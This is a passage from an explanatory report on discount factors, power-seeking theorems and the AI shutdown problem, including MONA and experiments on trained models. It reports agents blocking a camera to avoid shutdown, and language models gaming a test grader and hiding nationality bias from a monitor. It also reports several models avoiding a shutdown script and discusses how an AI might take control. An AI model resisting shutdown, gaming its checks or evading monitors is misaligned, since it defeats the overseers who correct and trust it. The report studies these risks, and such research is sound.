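The discount factor can also matter when only one state gives reward, if some routes to that state are risky. Suppose a shortcut reaches the state in one step but destroys the agent half the time, while a safe route takes three steps. The safe route is better only if γ³ > γ/2, which means γ must be above about 0.71. With a lower γ, the agent takes the shortcut despite the risk of being destroyed.

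Language models trained on tasks with checkable answers also receive sparse rewards, but in a different sense. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes a set-up in which reward arrives only at the end of an episode and γ is typically 1. Different endings can have different scores, so there is competition between goals. If all episodes had the same length, lowering γ would not change the ranking of the endings, because it would shrink every score by the same factor. Lowering γ matters when the agent can finish early. For example, a score of 0.8 after 10 steps is worth more than a score of 1 after 50 steps unless γ is above about 0.994.

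### Rewards of very different sizes

A reward distribution with a few very large values comes close to the case of a single paying state. The table shows how often waiting is best when we distribute four values among Shutdown, Wait, A and B in every possible way. (The reward at Start doesn't affect the choice.)

| Values | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
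| 1, 20, 400, 8,000 | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

At γ = 0.1, the tendency to wait disappears with evenly spaced values, but with the widely spaced values it is as strong as with a single reward. The agent goes wherever the 8,000 is, because even a delay that cuts it to a tenth leaves 800, which is more than 400.

This works only down to a certain γ. A reward that arrives d steps later than another must be more than 1/γᵈ times as large to be worth more after discounting. At γ = 0.01, a one-step delay reduces the 8,000 to 80, which is less than 400, and waiting is best in only 14 of the 24 arrangements. Longer delays require larger ratios, and at γ = 0.1 a six-step delay requires a ratio of more than a million.

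### Zero and the limit at zero

If we took γ = 0 literally, the discounted return of an agent with state-based reward would be just R(s₀), the reward of the state it already occupies, so all policies would tie. Turner and colleagues therefore define the optimal policies at γ = 0 as those that are optimal as γ approaches 0. They prove that this limit exists, because the set of optimal policies for a given reward function changes only finitely many times as γ varies between 0 and 1.

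As the discount factor γ approaches 0, the agent first compares the rewards of the next states. If they are equal, it compares the rewards one step later, and so on. So an agent with γ arbitrarily close to 0 can still choose on the basis of distant rewards, provided the nearer ones tie.

Ties are common when rewards take only a few values. Suppose each of the four relevant states in the fork example pays either 0 or 1, giving 16 reward functions. At every γ strictly between 0 and 1, and so also in the limit, waiting is strictly better under seven, shutting down is strictly better under five, and four are ties. An agent that looked only at the next state's reward would prefer waiting under four, prefer shutting down under four, and be indifferent under eight.

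An optimal policy by definition takes even tiny differences in discounted reward into account, but a trained system may not. At γ = 0.01, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for only 10⁻²⁰ as much, and noise in training could easily hide its effect.

### How long is a step?

The discount factor applies per step, so it says nothing about real time until someone specifies how long a step lasts. The half-life of a reward is the number of steps after which it counts for half as much:

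half-life = ln 2 / (−ln γ)

At γ = 0.99, a reward's weight halves after about 69 steps. That is 2.3 seconds for a game-playing agent that acts 30 times a second, and more than two months for an agent that makes one decision a day. A designer who makes each step k times as long must replace γ with γᵏ to keep the same horizon in real time. A γ of 0.99 per day is equivalent to about 0.9996 per hour or 0.74 per 30-day month.

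Changing the step length without adjusting γ changes the tendency. At γ = 0.99, the agent in the fork example waits with probability 66.5% if passing through Wait takes one step. If the designer divides that step into a hundred shorter ones, the probability falls to 1/2 + 0.99¹⁰⁰/6, or about 56%.

Longer steps can leave the tendency in place even when the horizon is short. If the agent chooses a complete plan in one step (shut down, wait and go to A, or wait and go to B) and immediately receives the reward of the final state, γ does not affect its choice. An agent with γ = 0 then waits in 2/3 of the variants, as does a far-sighted agent that moves one step at a time.

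### Rewards that already include the future

A low γ also has little effect if the reward itself reflects long-run value. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function R and any two discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, there is another reward function that produces the same optimal policies at the second discount factor as R does at the first. This function gives each state a reward equal to its optimal value under R at the first discount factor, minus the second discount factor times the highest expected value, measured the same way, that the agent can get at the next step.

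We can apply this to the five rewards from the start of this report, for which the agent waits at γ = 0.9 but shuts down at γ = 0.1. The table shows how to rewrite them so that the agent also waits at γ = 0.1.

| State | Original reward | Optimal value at γ = 0.9 | Rewritten reward for γ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.2 | 7.13 | 6.36 |
| Shutdown | 0.6 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
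| A | 0.3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 8 | 7.2 |

With the rewritten rewards and γ = 0.1, shutting down is worth 6.96, while waiting and then going to B is worth 7.13. The reward for Wait used to be lower than the reward for Shutdown, but now it is higher because it includes the value of being able to reach B.

At γ = 0.1, the tendency to wait survives if designers start with far-sighted goals and translate them into short-sighted rewards, but not if they choose the short-sighted rewards arbitrarily. The original reward function has 120 permutations, and waiting is best for 80 of them at γ = 0.9. If we rewrite each of the 120 separately for γ = 0.1, waiting is still best for 80. If we instead rewrite only the original function and then permute its five new values, waiting is best for 60, which is only half.

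Designers often reward agents at each step, because agents learn more easily from frequent feedback than from one score at the end. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), step rewards are a safe substitute for a final score when every action that maximises their total also maximises the expected final outcome. One way to meet this condition is potential-based shaping, which assigns each state a number and rewards the agent for increases in that number, with an adjustment for discounting. If the number is the state's optimal value, even an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses correctly.

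### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to make training safer. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers wouldn't want, at least two of which are needed for the hack to work.

At each step, the agent receives the ordinary reward for that step plus an approval reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training maximises only the sum for the current step, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's judgement of each step, not by finding out which early actions lead to high rewards later.

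Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reward is the expected optimal value of the next state, the myopic agent's policy is optimal for the original task. In the fork example with the original rewards and an overseer who discounts the future at γ = 0.9, the agent would receive 5.60 for shutting down and 7.13 for waiting, so it would avoid shutdown even though its own γ is 0.

They also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control the states and rewards that come after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent does. The two results are compatible because the agent in the fork example waits only to get the overseer's approval. It still has an incentive to influence that approval, for example by misleading a human rater about an action's consequences.

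### What happened in the experiments

In the experiment closest to the shutdown problem, Farquhar and colleagues used a 4 × 4 grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent is supposed to deliver just one. But if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it prevents the shutdown and can deliver both.

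Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned to block the camera, while MONA agents delivered one box and stopped. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for neural-network agents from the released data. Ordinary training produced reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% for reward hacking and 99.9% for the intended behaviour.

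The agent's good behaviour depended on the approval reward as well as on γ = 0. The approval reward came from the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box, so it already favoured the intended behaviour. If the overseer had instead scored actions by their true long-run value under the flawed reward, the optimality theorem implies that the myopic agent would have learned to block the camera. The short horizon still matters because it stops the agent from discovering this strategy on its own when the overseer doesn't recommend it. Farquhar and colleagues also started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed this behaviour.

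The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

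In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is about what the MONA model scored. The ordinarily trained model scored higher by writing more negative summaries for one nationality, which the automatic monitor didn't catch. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced the ordinarily trained model's performance but hardly affected the MONA model's.

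### When approval depends on outcomes

In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of a model read each summary and made a decision, and the approval reward depended on that decision. The agent was still myopic, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries because doing so improved the frozen model's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual results. In the extreme case, an overseer who runs the whole episode and uses the final reward as approval recreates ordinary training.

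Real overseers can't supply a perfect value function, so Heath tested approval from learned classifiers. In the best calibrated run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. The pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails at the task may not have learned enough to hack the reward.

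MONA also has drawbacks when it works. An agent trained with it will miss good plans whose value its overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which experts at first took for a blunder by the Go program AlphaGo. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, so designers have to keep steps short enough for an overseer to evaluate.

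A shorter horizon is not always safer. An agent may take the first step of a reward hack because that step has a high reward by itself, and then be close enough to the larger reward to pursue it deliberately. A longer horizon also does not always lead to more reward. In one small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

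### Not caring about the future and not seeing it

People also call an agent short-sighted when it can't work out what will happen many steps ahead, which is different from having a low γ. In the comments on *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), Turner explains that the theorems use the discount factor and assume that the agent can compute the optimal policy. He agrees that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only within k steps of its current state.

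In the fork example, suppose an agent cares about long-run average reward and knows the reward for Shutdown, but doesn't yet know the rewards for A and B. If it expects those two rewards to be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it values Wait at 2/3, which is Wait's formal power. It waits whenever the reward for Shutdown is below 2/3, which happens as often as waiting is best for an agent that knows every reward. This agent seeks power directly, as a substitute for knowing the rewards for A and B.

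Limited planning can even strengthen the tendency. In the post's example, someone can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third career but still allows college afterwards. This matches the earlier environment with N and E, so a far-sighted person who knows what each career pays usually goes straight to college. But if they learn what the careers pay only after choosing a school, the trade school has the higher expected pay under uniform rewards (3/4 against 2/3), so they should always choose it if the delay is only a small drawback. Vanessa Kosoy adds in the comments that powerful positions may also be more robust, because someone with many routes to a goal can lose a few and still reach it.

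The heuristic depends on what the agent assumes about the future beyond its planning limit. If it treats that future as worth nothing, it behaves much more like a myopic agent. In Camera Dropbox, agents with a short optimisation horizon and no approval reward didn't block the camera, but they didn't deliver a box either.

An agent may also be unable to use options that formally exist. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment in which going left leads to two easily reached end states. Going right leads to three, but reaching two of them requires finding a specific action for each among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the formal power is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that hasn't found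 the two rare actions has more usable power on the left, because it can reach only one end state on the right, which is worth 1/2 on average.

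## From counts of reward functions to predictions about real systems

A trained system has whatever goals its training gave it, if it has goals at all. To get from "most reward functions in each orbit favour keeping options open" to "this system will probably seek power", we need at least five more premises:

1. The system will face situations like those in the theorems, where it has more distinct outcomes to choose from if it keeps running than if it shuts down.
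2. It pursues a goal, and that goal concerns states or outcomes more than its own actions.
3. The goal gives later outcomes enough weight to be worth waiting for.
4. The goals that training could have produced are spread widely enough across each orbit that what most of the orbit favours is also what training is likely to produce.
5. Keeping options open, in the mathematical sense, involves something people have reason to fear, such as resisting shutdown or taking control away from them.

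Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, and they made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Turner and Tadepalli's later result also covers agents that aren't optimal, but it is still a count over parameters.

### What a larger set of options amounts to

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the kind of instrumental convergence that arguments for catastrophe need, which is that many agents are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

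A theorem about shutdown concerns what an agent does when someone tries to switch it off, not whether it would try to take over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, and Thorstad is right that this conjecture needs its own argument. But an agent that resists shutdown removes a safeguard even if it would not try to take over, so the shutdown theorem would still matter if it applied to real systems.

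Thorstad also doubts that the danger would last. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move around in Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorems imply that entering it tends to be optimal. In the fork example, replacing Shutdown with ten states where the agent can stay gives twelve lasting options, and waiting is best in only 2/12 of the variants. Anyone who trusts the count must therefore accept that designers can fix the problem by building a Dreamland. In Thorstad's view, replying that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting alike means abandoning the counting argument.

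The second answer still uses counting. If all ten sheep-counting states are the same as far as the agent's goal is concerned, they share a single value, and waiting is again best in 2/3 of the variants. Many outcomes outside Dreamland can still have different values, because they differ in things an agent might care about, such as money or scientific discoveries. As with the action logger, adding states to the environment doesn't by itself change which differences matter to the agent's goal. But someone has to find out which differences matter to a real system's goal before relying on the count.

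One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense, either. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

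### How likely is each goal?

Even with the right list of outcomes, the share of permutations that favour an outcome doesn't measure how likely an agent is to choose it, because the agent acts on the values it actually has. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping her has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 permutations, but he is no more likely to commit a crime. He thinks a superintelligent system with imperfect training could likewise reliably learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

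We know a good deal about how people come to care about old ladies. But if we knew nothing about an agent's goals, we would have no reason to consider one permutation more likely than another. Tarsney uses permutations to represent this ignorance. The disagreement is therefore about how much we know about the goals that training produces.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from ignorance of the agent's desires, but lets those desires range over whole worlds, or complete ways things could turn out. In the decisions he considers most realistic, a world includes the agent's own choices, so an agent can care about how it gets a result as well as the result itself. He assumes that every world has the same expected value, that values equally far above and below this average are equally likely, and that the values of different worlds are independent.

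In a one-off choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. When there are three or more options, those with more certain results are more likely to be the best, provided the values of worlds follow a normal distribution. Suppose one act has a certain result and two others each have ten equally likely results. The certain act is best about 43% of the time, and each of the others about 28%. Averaging over ten results pulls a gamble's value towards the middle, so it is less likely to be the best option and also less likely to be the worst. This bias doesn't necessarily favour survival, because, as Gallow points out, a new and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by staying alive than by ending its life.

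Gallow's model represents time as the order of stages in a plan, and a delayed prize loses no value. In one example, an agent is offered five different prizes, one per day. Taking a prize ends the game, and the agent must take the last one if it refuses the others. It waits on the first day with probability 4/5. Choices that lead to more choices therefore have an advantage. Gallow also finds that agents are often more likely to keep their desires than to change them, because an agent with new desires may later choose something that its present desires rank lower.

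A discount factor would weaken the bias towards waiting. If each prize is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, and each day of delay multiplies that value by γ, the chance of waiting falls from 80% to about 63% at γ = 0.9 and about 5% at γ = 0.1. If prizes can also be bad, with values spread evenly from −1 to 1, the chance at γ = 0.1 is about 51%, because the agent waits whenever today's prize is clearly bad.

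Keeping more choices for later can also mean risking death. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game lasts at most two rounds and the values of the five possible endings are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the agent plays in the first round about 64% of the time. Gallow concludes that the biases he finds give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

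The weak point in Gallow's argument is the assumption that the values of different worlds are independent, so that having a million dollars after pressing the left button and having a million dollars after pressing the right button get unrelated values. Gallow defends including the agent's choices in the description of a world by noting that an agent calculating the digits of π might not want to interrupt its work to take over the world. That is a good reason to allow for such preferences, but an agent that only wants more digits would value two worlds with the same digits equally. If many learned goals likewise don't depend on how an outcome is reached, Gallow's model understates the advantage of having more outcomes to choose from.

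### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney defends a more general result than the theorems about rewards on states. His agents have utilities over the final outcomes of a finite decision tree, which puts choices and chance events in order but involves no discounting. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change an assignment's probability, that no range of utility functions has probability zero, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

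He measures power by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Extra money might do this by raising the chance of success at whatever the agent wants. Survival usually meets at least the weaker condition, since a living agent can typically get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

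The ranking can fail when a choice opens up some possibilities and closes off others, as most real choices do. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any single outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In another, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, the agent's best expected reward is 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. If one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0, it is 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. So we can't predict which position the agent will choose without knowing how many of the outcomes it values.

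Such trade-offs matter less if an agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Suppose an agent values its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. If its present position is worth 0.5, it will accept any risk of the worst outcome below 50% to gain absolute power, but if its position is worth 0.95, it will accept only a risk below 5%. Tarsney's result is therefore most predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining control and little to lose. He expects it to predict less in a world of many competing agents, where none can expect to gain that much power.

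Discounting would matter here too. Suppose taking control requires 100 steps with no reward, after which the agent gets 1 per step, while carrying on as before gives 0.5 per step. Taking control is then worth the same as a constant reward of γ¹⁰⁰ per step. That is about 0.90 at γ = 0.999 but only 0.37 at γ = 0.99, so only the more far-sighted agent would take control.

| Source | What goals range over | How time enters |
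| --- | --- | --- |
| Thorstad, on Turner and colleagues' theorems | States | A discount factor, or average reward for shutdown |
| Gallow | Whole worlds, including the agent's choices | Stages of a plan, with no discounting |
| Tarsney | Final outcomes | Stages of a decision tree, with no discounting |

Tarsney acknowledges that he hasn't argued that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. They might, for example, be averse to seeking power. He replies that if we are ignorant of an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. But developers who train an aversion into a system are not that ignorant. His argument still has some force if developers can't be confident before deployment that the training has worked. As he says, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry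 about.

### The reward in training and the goal that results

In an ordinary MDP, the reward function defines the agent's goal. Turner argued in 2022 that trained systems, by contrast, do not pursue reward. During training, a high reward strengthens whatever in the system produced the rewarded action. Reward therefore shapes the policy, but the trained system need not represent the reward or act to increase it.

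Rewarding the sales agent for revenue during training could strengthen a habit of being polite, a desire for customers to reply, or a desire for the company to have more money. If polite messages bring replies and replies bring sales, all three could earn a high reward. But the habit concerns the agent's own actions, the desire for replies concerns what it observes, and the desire for money concerns the state of the world. So we can't tell from the training reward alone which power-seeking result is relevant.

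This changed Turner's view of his own theorems. He had defended studying optimal policies as a simpler problem that researchers should understand before turning to realistic agents. He later wrote that he had been very wrong to resist the criticism that this focus was misguided. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about a system's internal goals, defined over the concepts it uses for planning, rather than about the best policy for a reward function.

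*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the counting argument to learned goals. It defines the training-compatible goals as the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training data. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

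Krakovna and Kramar then consider a new state from which the agent can either shut down or continue. It can't reach any state it visited in training from there. Changing the rewards of unvisited states doesn't affect the rewards the agent received in training, so they treat the changed reward functions as training-compatible too. (This also requires that the agent could not have reached the new states during training. Otherwise a higher reward there could make some action it never tried better than the one it took.)

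The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state. The agent gets the shutdown reward only once, but it can keep revisiting a recurrent state and collect the reward each time. If all rewards are non-negative and γ is high enough, the swap therefore turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing. If this holds for n recurrent states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

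For a state where the agent can stay forever, γ is high enough if the discounted number of visits exceeds 1. If the agent arrives after d steps, that number is γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ). The table shows the guarantee when there are four such states, which are 1, 2, 3 and 10 steps away.

| γ | States that meet the condition | Guaranteed share for avoiding shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 2/3 |
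| 0.7 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4/5 |

Krakovna and Kramar turn these shares into probabilities by assuming that training is equally likely to produce each compatible goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this assumption makes experience irrelevant to new situations. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an unattended albino snake alone than to steal it. Modern systems learn features such as theft and danger, which they can recognise in unfamiliar situations. If reward depends on such features, swapping the values of theft and honesty in the new situation would also change what was optimal in training, so the swapped goal would no longer fit the data.

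This is a convincing objection to equal probabilities, but a system that learns features may still learn the wrong ones. The CoinRun agent, for example, generalised from the end of the level. Training can similarly fail to distinguish "obey shutdown requests" from "obey shutdown requests when disobedience would bring a penalty". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with broad misaligned goals would behave well in training because it expected supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour would receive a high reward, which would reinforce the misaligned goals. Training could therefore make power-seeking more likely than equal probabilities suggest if this argument is right, or much less likely if Thorstad is right, and counting the compatible goals doesn't settle which.

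Thorstad adds that a goal can depend on whether anyone has asked the agent to stop. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but prefers to drop them when told to. An AI system could have similar conditional preferences, and it could also take an urgent request as evidence that continuing would do harm. A reward function can express such preferences only if its states or histories record the request. This is another reason to check what the learned goal is defined over before applying a theorem about shutdown.

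### The horizon that the system learns

Predictions about behaviour also depend on the discount factor the system has learned. According to *Why wait?* (2026), reinforcement learning researchers mostly choose γ for computational convenience, so the value in the training code is weak evidence of how far ahead the finished system's goals extend. Low-γ training such as MONA limits how far ahead rewards count during training, but that doesn't by itself determine the horizon of every goal the system might have.

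A system's behaviour in training may not reveal the horizon it learned either. In the fork example, waiting and then going to B is optimal under both the original rewards at γ = 0.9 and the rewritten rewards at γ = 0.1. Suppose a system learns one of these goals, and B later becomes unavailable.

| Route | Original rewards, γ = 0.9 | Rewritten rewards, γ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | 5.60 | 6.96 |
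| Wait, then B (available only in training) | 7.13 | 7.13 |
| Wait, then A | 3.08 | 7.08 |

The far-sighted agent now shuts down, but the short-sighted one still waits, because losing B doesn't change how much it values Wait. So even if we knew a system had learned a short horizon, we couldn't infer that it would accept shutdown without also knowing which intermediate states it had learned to value.

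Measuring the horizon of a trained system could be difficult. Researchers have trouble measuring it even in people. *Why wait?* notes that human discount rates are hard to identify and, when measured, predict behaviour poorly outside the laboratory.

### Experiments on trained models

The ideal experiment would train otherwise identical systems with different horizons, or with rewards over different things, and measure how often they avoid shutdown or acquire resources. The experiment with small Camera Dropbox agents comes close to the horizon version. A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found related experiments, but no others that vary the horizon and measure either behaviour.

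*CEO-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents run a simulated company. In one variant, the simulation lasts 50 days, a tenth of the usual length, and the agents are told to maximise their cash balance over that period. No model finished with more cash than it started with. This variant changes the horizon in the instructions, not the horizon of a learned goal, and it measures only earnings. An agent that loses money may be incompetent, so the result is no evidence that a shorter horizon reduces the desire for resources.

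*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the InstrumentalEval benchmark to measure instrumental behaviour in versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think from before, during and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The rate was 25.0% after the model had learned from example responses, rose to 46.1% about 200 steps into reinforcement learning, and ended at 11.8%. In preliminary tests of a larger version with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.53% to 22.37%.

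These results count against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking. They don't isolate the effect of the horizon or the kind of reward, because the comparison was between stages of training. Alparslan and colleagues also warn that the judges who scored the answers agreed only moderately, so the changes are more informative than the exact rates.

Other evidence comes from changing a model's instructions. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction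 took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the prompt explained how to let it happen. The models seem to have been trying to finish the task they were given, and clearer instructions usually changed what they did. This behaviour is better explained by a goal that depends on people's requests than by a fixed desire to survive. But nothing serious was at stake in the maths problems, so we can infer little from the experiment about a system that expects to lose something it values highly.

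The experiment that comes closest to changing the kind of objective is a test of a proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025). The paper suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent prefers two coins to one if both episodes last five steps, but has no preference between a five-step episode and a two-step one. A utility function that ranks every outcome can't represent these preferences, so the counts over utility functions don't apply to them.

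Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). In their small gridworlds, an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the episode. During training, they reward the agent for varying the length of its episodes while collecting as many coins as it can in the time available. They measure neutrality about length as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measure usefulness by comparing the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in an episode of that length.

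On gridworlds not seen in training, agents trained with the new reward were 11% more useful than default agents with one standard learning algorithm and 17% more useful with another. The team also fine-tuned language models. In October 2026, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that some of the earlier language-model results were partly due to the order of the answer options. The team repeated the tests with the options in random order on four models, including Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. The models again generalised to being neutral and useful in new contexts.

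This is evidence that training can weaken a preference for longer episodes, at least in simple settings. When there are two possible episode lengths, a neutral agent still chooses the longer one about half the time, so the experiment doesn't show that it would obey a request to stop. Thorstad also objects that the team's measure of usefulness ignores what an agent loses by stopping early. If a short episode offers one coin and a long one offers 100, a perfectly neutral agent collects an average of 50.5 coins and still gets the maximum usefulness score, while an ordinary agent collects 100.
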